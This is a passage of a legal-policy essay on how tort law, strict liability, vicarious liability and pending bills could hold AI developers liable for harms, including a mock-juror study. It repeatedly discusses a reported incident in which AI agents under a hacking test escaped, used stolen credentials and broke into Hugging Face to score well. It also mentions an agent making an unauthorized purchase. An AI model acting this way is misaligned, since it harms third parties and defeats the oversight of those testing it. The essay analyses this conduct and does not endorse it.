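How the developer supplies the model probably matters more. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers is still running it when the harm occurs and could stop it, so it seems to be carrying on an activity. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closer to Monsanto, because other people then decide what to do with the model. This result is perverse if open release is riskier, since a developer could escape strict liability by giving up control.

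### The intrusion and the wrong dose

| Question | July 2026 intrusion | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| What was the activity? | Testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards | Running a public chatbot |
| Is it in common usage? | No | Probably |
| Does a large risk remain despite care? | Plausibly, but the evidence is thin | Probably not |
| Was the harm physical? | Probably not | Yes |
| Was the developer running the model? | Yes | Yes, if it hosted the chatbot |
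| Did the victim seek a benefit from the activity? | No | Yes |

Both claims would probably fail under current law, but for nearly opposite reasons. Hugging Face had no part in the activity that harmed it, which was unusual and arguably dangerous, but strict liability doesn't cover the kind of loss it suffered. The patient suffered a physical injury, but from something that hundreds of millions of people do every week, which is probably too common to count as abnormally dangerous.

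The factor in the last row of the table can also bar a claim. Under the Restatement (Third), strict liability doesn't cover people who came into contact with the activity to get some benefit from it, as a vet does when treating a tiger. The patient falls under this rule because they consulted the chatbot for advice. The rule would also affect real cases, such as the one Bowen Wan's parents brought against OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and that she died as a result. Negligence and product liability suit such claims better.

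The break-in would be a serious candidate for strict liability if the agents had disabled the pumps at a water plant and people had fallen ill. The victims would then have physical injuries from an uncommon activity that they had no part in, and the dispute would be about how much risk remained after reasonable care.

### Should courts or legislatures extend the rule?

Weil accepts that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a major legal innovation. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), published after the intrusion, calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Supporters and critics therefore disagree mostly about what the law should become.

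One argument for extending the rule is that victims cannot examine a developer's conduct or the workings of its models. Henson wants to spare them from proving negligence, and UK Human Rights Blog treats the same difficulty as the main argument for a new strict rule, though it doubts that courts will create one. The argument has some precedent. In 1972 Washington's highest court held a trucking company strictly liable after a gasoline trailer exploded and killed a driver, partly because such explosions destroy the evidence of what went wrong. But missing evidence alone does not justify strict liability, because courts can instead let juries infer negligence from an obvious malfunction. This helps less when the developer was careful, because victims then have no negligence to prove and need strict liability to recover damages.

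Ramakrishnan objects that no clear line separates abnormally dangerous capabilities from others. A model that can carry out a long attack on a power company may seem to qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code does, or one that finds them only in simple code. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to cause and how good the reasons are for releasing them, and negligence already considers both. Posner had a similar worry in the tank car case. Acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd on a list of 125 hazardous materials, so a ruling against Cyanamid might have covered dozens of other chemicals.

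This objection is persuasive when the line depends on what a model can do, since the same skill helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. It is weaker when the line depends on the developer's conduct, because running agents that can attack real systems, with reduced safeguards and some route to the internet, is no harder to define than blasting near houses.

Some people who work on AI safety also oppose extending strict liability to frontier AI development. They argue that courts imposed strict liability for blasting and wild animals after these had injured people and experts agreed about the danger, whereas frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe and experts disagree about how likely one is. They would rather give developers specific duties and make them prove that they met them.

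The July intrusion answers part of this objection, because agents have now escaped and attacked strangers, but it is not evidence of deaths or of damage on the scale of a burst reservoir. Reversing the burden of proof would also help many victims, but a developer that could prove it had been careful would still pay nothing for the risk that remained despite its care.

Scholars disagree more deeply about how much an activity's benefits should count. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, warns that if judges use strict liability as a policy tool, they can label the industries they favor "ordinarily" dangerous and give them a lenient negligence rule that works as a subsidy. Ramakrishnan would accept some subsidy to protect benefits to outsiders. This seems right for a chatbot that answers medical questions, but it is harder to see why Hugging Face should subsidize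 OpenAI's tests.

Supporters of strict liability do not need to apply it to all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against proposals to do so, and Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also argue that different uses and harms need different rules. A LawAI commentary proposes strict liability at least where harm comes from the inherent danger of building systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behavior. A legislature can draw such distinctions in advance, while courts can draw them only one case at a time. A legislature can also decide whether harm to data is enough for strict liability.

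### The Future of Life Institute's bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity. Judges would therefore not have to decide whether the activity is common or how much risk remains after care. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm" that a frontier model caused, which means any of the following:

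- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or add up over any 12 months across all of a developer's models, and property damage also adds up over 12 months. The bill uses a federal statute's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers virtual as well as physical systems, so a purely digital attack could qualify if it hit a vital enough system. Hugging Face's loss would fall far short of qualifying.

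Under the bill, a frontier developer is a company that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, or basic calculations, in a training run and that develops or controls a frontier model. The figure is in brackets so that each state can choose its own. A frontier model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, says that the model itself must have passed the computing threshold. But the bill's text applies the threshold only to the developer, so it would also cover a smaller model from a company that once trained a large one.

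The definition also includes any company with day-to-day managerial control over the developer's work on models, so a large corporate group could not easily avoid liability by moving dangerous training into a thinly funded subsidiary, as chemical companies could after *Bestfoods*. Passive investors and lenders are not liable.

If several developers contributed to a model, for example if one trained it and another fine-tuned it, they are jointly and severally liable, so victims can collect the whole amount from any one of them. The developer that pays can recover from the others in proportion to their contributions to the harm. Developers whose part was too remote are not liable.

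A developer that releases a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, during the next five years. This removes the advantage that the common law might give to a developer that gives up control. But it also makes the developer liable for other people's decisions for years, even though it cannot recall downloaded copies. The five-year limit makes the liability somewhat easier to insure, though dangerous copies may still be in use after it expires.

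The bill exempts everyone else not controlled by a frontier developer: companies that deploy models or build them into products, resellers, cloud providers, suppliers of data and software tools, users and accredited universities. They remain liable under other laws, such as negligence. Developers could not use contracts to shift their own liability to these parties, and victims could ignore arbitration clauses and liability waivers. If a pharmacy chain carelessly misused a model, the developer would therefore pay most of the damages, which would weaken the chain's reason to be careful unless victims also sued it.

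Under the bill, developers could not defend themselves by arguing that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill has no exception for misuse, so a developer would also be liable if a terrorist used its model to make a biological weapon. State attorneys general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, and that limit would not apply when critical infrastructure is involved. The bill does not cap damages, but it also does not require insurance, so victims of a $50 billion disaster could collect only what the developers had.

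An Illinois bill, SB 3444, used similar thresholds to limit liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that the bill would protect developers from liability for such disasters if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A careless developer could therefore avoid liability for harms for which the Future of Life Institute would hold even a careful developer liable.

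### Incentives below the threshold

At common law, a company that carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for small harms as well as large ones. But the bill treats frontier development as ultra-hazardous, in the words of the Future of Life Institute, "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". Smaller accidents stay under negligence and product liability. Even the $1 billion accident in the worked example would not meet the property threshold, because the bill requires more than $1 billion in damage.

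A careful developer may therefore owe full damages for an accident just above the threshold and nothing for one just below it. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of causing $1.1 billion of property damage, and an emergency shutdown system would limit the damage to $950 million. The system prevents $1.5 million of expected harm but saves the developer $11 million in expected damages, so the developer might pay seven times the value of the harm prevented. Once the damage is down to $950 million, a developer that meets the negligence standard has no financial reason to reduce it further.

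Adding up injuries over 12 months creates a similar jump in liability. If each injury costs $50,000, a careful developer owes nothing under the bill for the first 499, but the 500th makes it liable for all of them, or $25 million. The count also depends more on a chatbot's popularity than on its safety. The dosing chatbot with the database check would reach 500 injuries if it answered 1.25 billion questions a year. A chatbot without the check that answered only 50 million would injure 100 people and stay below the threshold, although each answer was five times as likely to injure someone.

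The threshold also excludes most of the near misses for which Weil wants punitive damages. The bill applies only when the harm is large enough to make bankruptcy a real possibility, and strict liability then does less to encourage care. Few companies that can afford such large training runs would go bankrupt over a $1 billion accident, but a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt any of them.

A high threshold keeps most medical advice and other everyday uses out of the strict rule, which limits the pressure on developers to make their models refuse too much. It may also make the law easier to enact. But a legislature could get much of this benefit by limiting the rule to third-party injuries or to particular activities, and then making developers pay for every physical injury the rule covers, large or small.

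An earlier plan from the Future of Life Institute (2024) based liability on a system's capability instead of the outcome. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems would be strictly liable, and developers of somewhat less capable ones would be presumed negligent unless they proved otherwise. This gives developers a reason to prevent small accidents as well as large ones. But it requires someone to measure capability reliably beforehand, which is harder than counting deaths afterward.

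## Treating the model's acts as the developer's own

If a delivery driver runs a red light at work and hits a pedestrian, the driver's employer has to pay, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver with perfect care. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The employer's liability is strict, but the pedestrian must still show that the driver committed a tort in the course of the job. Some legal scholars want developers or deployers to answer for AI models in the same way. Such a rule would not require a sale or an unusually dangerous activity, so it could cover a break-in by a developer's own AI agents during an internal test.

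The usual reasons for holding employers liable for harm their employees cause also apply to AI developers. Few employees could pay for a serious accident, and a model has no assets. Employers also decide how many drivers to send out, a decision courts seldom review under negligence, and developers similarly decide how many agents to run.

### Who is the employer, and what is the job?

Anat Lior's "AI Entities as AI Agents" (2020) compares AI systems to agents in the legal sense, who act on behalf of a principal, and argues that the principal should be strictly liable for them. Mihailis Diamantis's "Employed Algorithms" (2023) proposes that a company employs an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. A pharmacy chain that runs a chatbot on its website would probably count as the chatbot's employer. The chatbot's developer might too, if it hosts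 the model and can change it or switch it off.

An employer is liable for an employee's torts only if they fall within the scope of the job. In 1834 an English judge distinguished a servant who takes a detour while on his master's business from one who goes off "on a frolic of his own". Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who sends an AI agent to buy party supplies. Along the way, the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Holding the user or developer liable for that fraud would stretch the doctrine a long way.

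The Hugging Face intrusion fits better, because the agents broke in to do well on the test OpenAI had set them. A salesman who lies to close a sale is acting within his job even if his employer forbids lying. OpenAI could reply that cheating defeated the purpose of the test, but some courts do not require the employee to be serving the employer's purposes. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk sailor returning to his ship opened valves on the dry dock where it was under repair, and the dock flooded. The court held the government liable as his employer, because such mishaps are a characteristic risk of keeping a crew at a dock. Break-ins are at least as characteristic a risk of testing agents for their ability to break in.

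### When has a model committed a tort?

Some torts require intent. Fraud, for instance, requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not care whether it is true. In "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that companies could escape such rules by replacing people with software, since current AI systems do not have intentions as people do.

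Ayres and Balkin propose using objective standards, which the law already applies to people in many areas. A court can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. Alternatively, the law can disregard intent and require reasonable care or impose strict liability. Either way, the obligation falls on the people and organizations that design, deploy and use the system. Ayres and Balkin add that some intent requirements protect human freedom, such as the rule that shields honest mistakes about public figures from defamation suits, and that software has no such freedom to protect.

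Ramakrishnan thinks the worry about intent is unfounded because an agent that pursues goals has intentions in the sense that matters to tort law, whether or not it is conscious. On this view, a court would have little trouble finding intent if a model hired a hitman. The break-in is also an easy case on either view, since the agents used other people's credentials.

If a court treated the break-in as OpenAI's own intentional act, Hugging Face would have a better claim than under any other route. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets victims of deliberate hacking sue for losses that include the cost of responding to the intrusion. They may not be able to recover that cost through negligence or product liability claims.

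Carelessness is harder to attribute to a model. The dosing case looks simple, because a pharmacist who told a customer to take ten times the right dose would be negligent. In the appendicitis case, a good doctor might have given the same answer, so the model committed no tort and the developer owes nothing. This distinction is sensible. It also gives developers less reason to make their models refuse medical questions, since developers would pay only for mistakes that a competent professional would not make. But the result depends on comparing the chatbot to a professional, because a neighbor who misremembered a dose would probably owe nothing.

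Some scholars, including Diamantis in a 2025 article, would compare error rates instead of individual answers. That is more lenient than the rule for people, because a pharmacist with an excellent record is still liable for one careless slip. Ramakrishnan points out that the comparison becomes circular once professionals rely on the model. If doctors working alone miss a disease in 6 percent of cases, and nine in ten now follow a model that misses it in 8 percent, the profession's average is 7.8 percent. The model then looks close to average, although it misses a third more cases than unaided doctors do.

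A court could avoid this by using error rates from before doctors had the model. But there may be no such record for a general-purpose model that does something new. Ramakrishnan's example is an assistant that runs every system in a house and burns the house down. No human job is comparable, and it is unclear whether to compare the assistant with AI systems that have the same architecture, do the same tasks or use the same amount of computing power.

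### Blameless models and careless developers

A model can behave reasonably and still injure someone because its developer was careless. Suppose the developer connects its chatbot to a drug database with a misplaced decimal point, and the chatbot repeats the wrong figure. A pharmacist who relied on a standard reference work would not be negligent, so arguably the chatbot isn't either, and the patient would recover nothing under vicarious liability. If the chatbot had made the figure up, the developer would be liable. Ramakrishnan, who makes this argument with a question about poisonous mushrooms, thinks it absurd that the developer's liability should depend on where the figure came from.

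In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user shows clear signs of being suicidal while talking to one of two chatbots on the same website. A week later she asks the other chatbot for the heights of nearby buildings, and it answers. The second chatbot had no sign that she was at risk, but the developer could have passed on the warning from the first. Vicarious liability also doesn't cover developers that publish a model's weights, because a downloaded model is no longer acting on its developer's behalf. Ramakrishnan compares such a developer to a charity that trains a young man who later commits a tort while working for someone else.

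Victims could still sue for negligence in all these cases, so the gaps matter only if vicarious liability replaces negligence. But adding it to negligence can distort a developer's choice of precautions. Suppose a chatbot injures 100 people a year, at $50,000 each. Further training would prevent 60 of the injuries, and the other 40 would come from answers that a careful professional might also have given. A filter at the same price would prevent 80 injuries, and the other 20 would come from plainly careless answers. Under vicarious liability, the developer would owe $1 million a year with the filter and nothing with the training. Unless it expected victims to prove that leaving out the filter was negligent, it would choose the training, and 20 more people would be injured each year than with the filter.

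These objections are strong for careless mistakes but much weaker for conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort. A break-in is not a reasonable mistake, however well the model was trained, so the developer can lower its liability only by preventing break-ins. A court can also recognize a break-in without evidence of error rates.

### Losses that negligence leaves out

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one large advantage. Negligence law protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts and a lender relied on them. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because people generally have no duty to avoid causing each other pure economic loss unless they have a special relationship. Such a duty could make someone liable to an unlimited number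 of people for one careless statement.

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI sales agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding a stranger. If the agent were human, the stranger could sue the shop for its employee's fraud. But since the agent is an AI, no human lied, and the developer may owe no duty, however badly it tested the agent. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts offering investment tips. Anyone who lost money on the tips would have no claim.

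Negligence law also usually does not cover severe emotional distress. There are narrow exceptions, such as for people who were in physical danger themselves or who saw a close relative killed. A child whom a chatbot drew into sexual conversations might therefore have no negligence claim. In most courts, an innocent shopper whom a faulty AI security agent locked inside a store would not have one either.

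Holding developers liable for all economic loss or distress would go too far. Some users grieved when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model, and few people would want the company to compensate them. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty, under which developers should take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them.

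Several arguments support this duty. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior. Courts have also created new torts, such as those that protect privacy, when existing law fell well short of what most people thought right. And a developer has a closer connection to an agent it made than an employer has to someone it hired. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who had defrauded them. The majority emphasized that the bank knew or should have known of the risk, while a dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic.

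The duty would fill much of the gap for Hugging Face. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a model that keeps entering a company's database without damaging it, forcing the company to spend heavily on investigation and protection. A court could borrow from the CFAA to define the wrong. The duty would also have to cover agents that escape before release, as OpenAI's did. Unlike vicarious liability, it can extend to careless outside testers and data suppliers, who could not plausibly be considered the model's employer. But it remains a negligence rule, so a careful developer would still pay nothing.

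### California's ban on a defense

Legislators have started to address these gaps. California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the state assembly gave it final approval by 78 votes to none (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

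An analysis for the California Legislature gives the example of a defendant who might argue that it is not liable for a system's misdiagnosis of a patient because the system acted independently. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, suggesting to a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument without needing a statute to do so.

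AB 316 therefore has a limited effect, and the law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law creates no new claim, so the patient in the dosing case must still prove negligence or a defect. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer that cannot argue that the agent acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which may persuade a jury for much the same reason.

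### The Rhode Island bills

The strict liability bill that Weil helped design, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), comes closest to putting vicarious liability into a statute. It would make developers liable for harm to non-users when a model does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if done by "an adult human of sound mind". The bill applies to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing to train, and to versions derived from them. It does not cover defamation.

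The bill takes an objective approach to intent, like Ayres and Balkin's. The court presumes that the model had the relevant state of mind if a person who acted the same way would have had it. The developer can rebut this presumption, but cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states. It can also escape liability by proving that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same work.

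Senator Victoria Gu, one of the bill's sponsors, described it as narrowly about accidental harm, according to What'sUpNewp (2025). But the bill also excludes conduct that the user, or a company that modified the model, could reasonably have anticipated. This could be a problem because, as news of break-ins by agents spreads, more users can anticipate them, and the developer's liability shrinks even when it was reasonable for the user to run the agent.

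The exclusion works even worse for internal tests, in which the developer is also the user. The more warnings OpenAI had, the easier it would be to argue that the company could have anticipated the break-in, and the weaker Hugging Face's strict liability claim would become. A court could avoid this by reading "user" to mean someone other than the developer, but the bill doesn't specify this. Hugging Face's cleanup costs also might not qualify, because the bill covers only injuries that meet the "actual harm element" of a negligence claim.

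A state senate committee held the companion bill for further study on 18 March 2025, as FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) records. The next year, representatives introduced a new version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), which went to the House Judiciary Committee. It drops the computing threshold and protects users as well as third parties, so it would cover the dosing case. In place of the anticipation test, it excludes conduct that resulted from the user's or modifier's negligence. This solves the problem of well-informed users but not that of internal tests.

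But the new version greatly strengthens the developer's defense. A developer could defeat every claim, including one for ordinary negligence, by proving that the model met the human standard of care. Suppose a cheap test would have led a developer to halve the number of appendicitis cases its chatbot misses. If the chatbot already does as well as a competent doctor, a patient whose appendicitis it missed could not sue over the developer's failure to run the test, though current law allows such a suit. Developers would have no legal reason to make a model safer than a person, even where that cost almost nothing.

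### Proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), operators would be liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew or should have known that their agents were capable of it.

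This is a fault rule. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it, so a case like the July intrusion would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. A victim like Hugging Face would mainly gain a civil claim for the cost of responding, without having to prove that any human intended the break-in. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that current law is hard to apply when agents hack and no human intended it. The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

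Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* likewise says it aims to help people harmed by AI claim damages. The SAFE AI Act, a wider discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Both drafts focus on third parties, for whom the economic case for strict liability is strongest.

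| Measure | Who is liable | To whom | For which acts | Must the liable party be at fault? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Creates no new liability, but limits the defenses of developers, modifiers and users | Any claimant | Any harm that existing law covers | Depends on the claim | In force since January 2026 |
| Rhode Island, 2025 | Developers of very large models | Non-users | Acts that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime by a person | No | Senate version held for study, March 2025 |
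| Rhode Island, 2026 | Developers, including companies that fine-tune a model | Anyone injured | The same | No | Sent to House committee, February 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers | Hacking victims, plus criminal liability | Hacking by agents | Yes | Introduced by October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Third parties | Harm caused by agents | Depends on the final text | Draft, October 2026 |
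| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Third parties | Unintended actions by models | Depends on the final text | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

### Dividing liability between developer, deployer and user

Vicarious liability determines who pays for the model's own acts, but the deployer or user may also have been careless. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed the state's first bill partly because a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over what deployers do with it. That objection is fair when customers run the model themselves, but less convincing when the developer hosts the agent and keeps its logs.

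In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using logs to divide liability according to where an agent departed from what the user had authorized. In one case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorized the outreach but not the purchase, and the log would show whether the agent ever asked him about it. Yao compares an agent changing its own goals without checking with anyone to an employee's frolic. The user, like an employer, would then not be liable, and the claim would fall on the developer under strict product liability.

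Holding users liable for actions they approve is a sensible way to divide blame between them and developers. But users do not always read what an agent asks them to approve, so a developer could shift liability to them by making its agents ask for confirmation at every step. Courts would have to consider whether a request gave the user a real chance to notice the danger.

The division matters most to the victim when a defendant cannot pay. Suppose a startup's agent deletes a stranger's business records, causing a $1 million loss. A jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the startup, 30 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the stranger, who kept no backups. The startup is bankrupt. If each defendant pays only its own share, as in many American states, the stranger gets $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the stranger can collect the full $900,000 from the developer, which is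 then left with a worthless claim against the startup. This gives the developer a reason to check how customers use its agents, but also to stop supplying small customers.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that American states differ on whether a defendant pays only its share of the damages or can be liable for the whole award. Colorado's new law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers in discrimination cases according to their relative fault, while the EU's product liability directive makes companies jointly and severally liable. Vicarious liability can change the result even where defendants normally pay only their shares. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two, and because the total of 64 percent exceeded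 the state's 60 percent threshold, the employer was liable for the whole award.

### An experiment with mock jurors

The law does not let a jury assign a share of responsibility to a model, because a model is not a legal person, so there is no such share to add to the developer's. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on what happens to the blame that people would otherwise put on the AI.

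The researchers recruited 199 Americans online. Each read two of four short stories about unintended harm: a fake kidnapping made convincing by a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that hurt a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. Participants first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In a final round, participants learned how their state-style rules would turn those percentages into money and could revise their answers.

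Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 36 percent gave the AI some of the blame at least once. Participants gave it some blame in about 40 percent of answers on the manuscript and deleted-data stories, where the researchers had made the deployer part of the causal chain, compared with 16 percent on the kidnapping story and 10 percent on the diet story.

Three participants first divided responsibility for the leaked manuscript the same way: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One later moved the AI's whole 15 percent to the deployer, as vicarious liability would. Another scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45, and cut the deployer's to 30. On a $100,000 loss, the increase in the victim's share would usually cost the victim $15,000. In the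 few states where any fault by the victim defeats a negligence claim, the victim would get nothing even with the original 10 percent share.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent), some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. But that figure includes answers in which the remaining parties' shares only rose in proportion, which makes sense only if the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share. After allowing for this scaling, the victim or user still received extra blame in 27 percent of answers. Some participants may have changed their minds on a second reading. They also decided alone from a paragraph of facts, without hearing evidence or deliberating as real jurors do. And the study treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so it cannot show how jurors would divide blame between them.

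The last round tested whether people adjust their findings to get the victim paid, and they rarely did. Participants who learned of a rule with a sharp threshold crossed it in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10 percent to exactly 51 percent, the level at which it would owe the full award, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the story.

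Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could make careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable without tempting many jurors to invent fault. This would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay. It would not help in the 23 answers where blame moved only to the victim, because courts deduct the victim's share before anyone pays. Counting the model's wrongful acts as the developer's would deal with those cases better, because jurors could assign the model's share directly to a company that can pay it.
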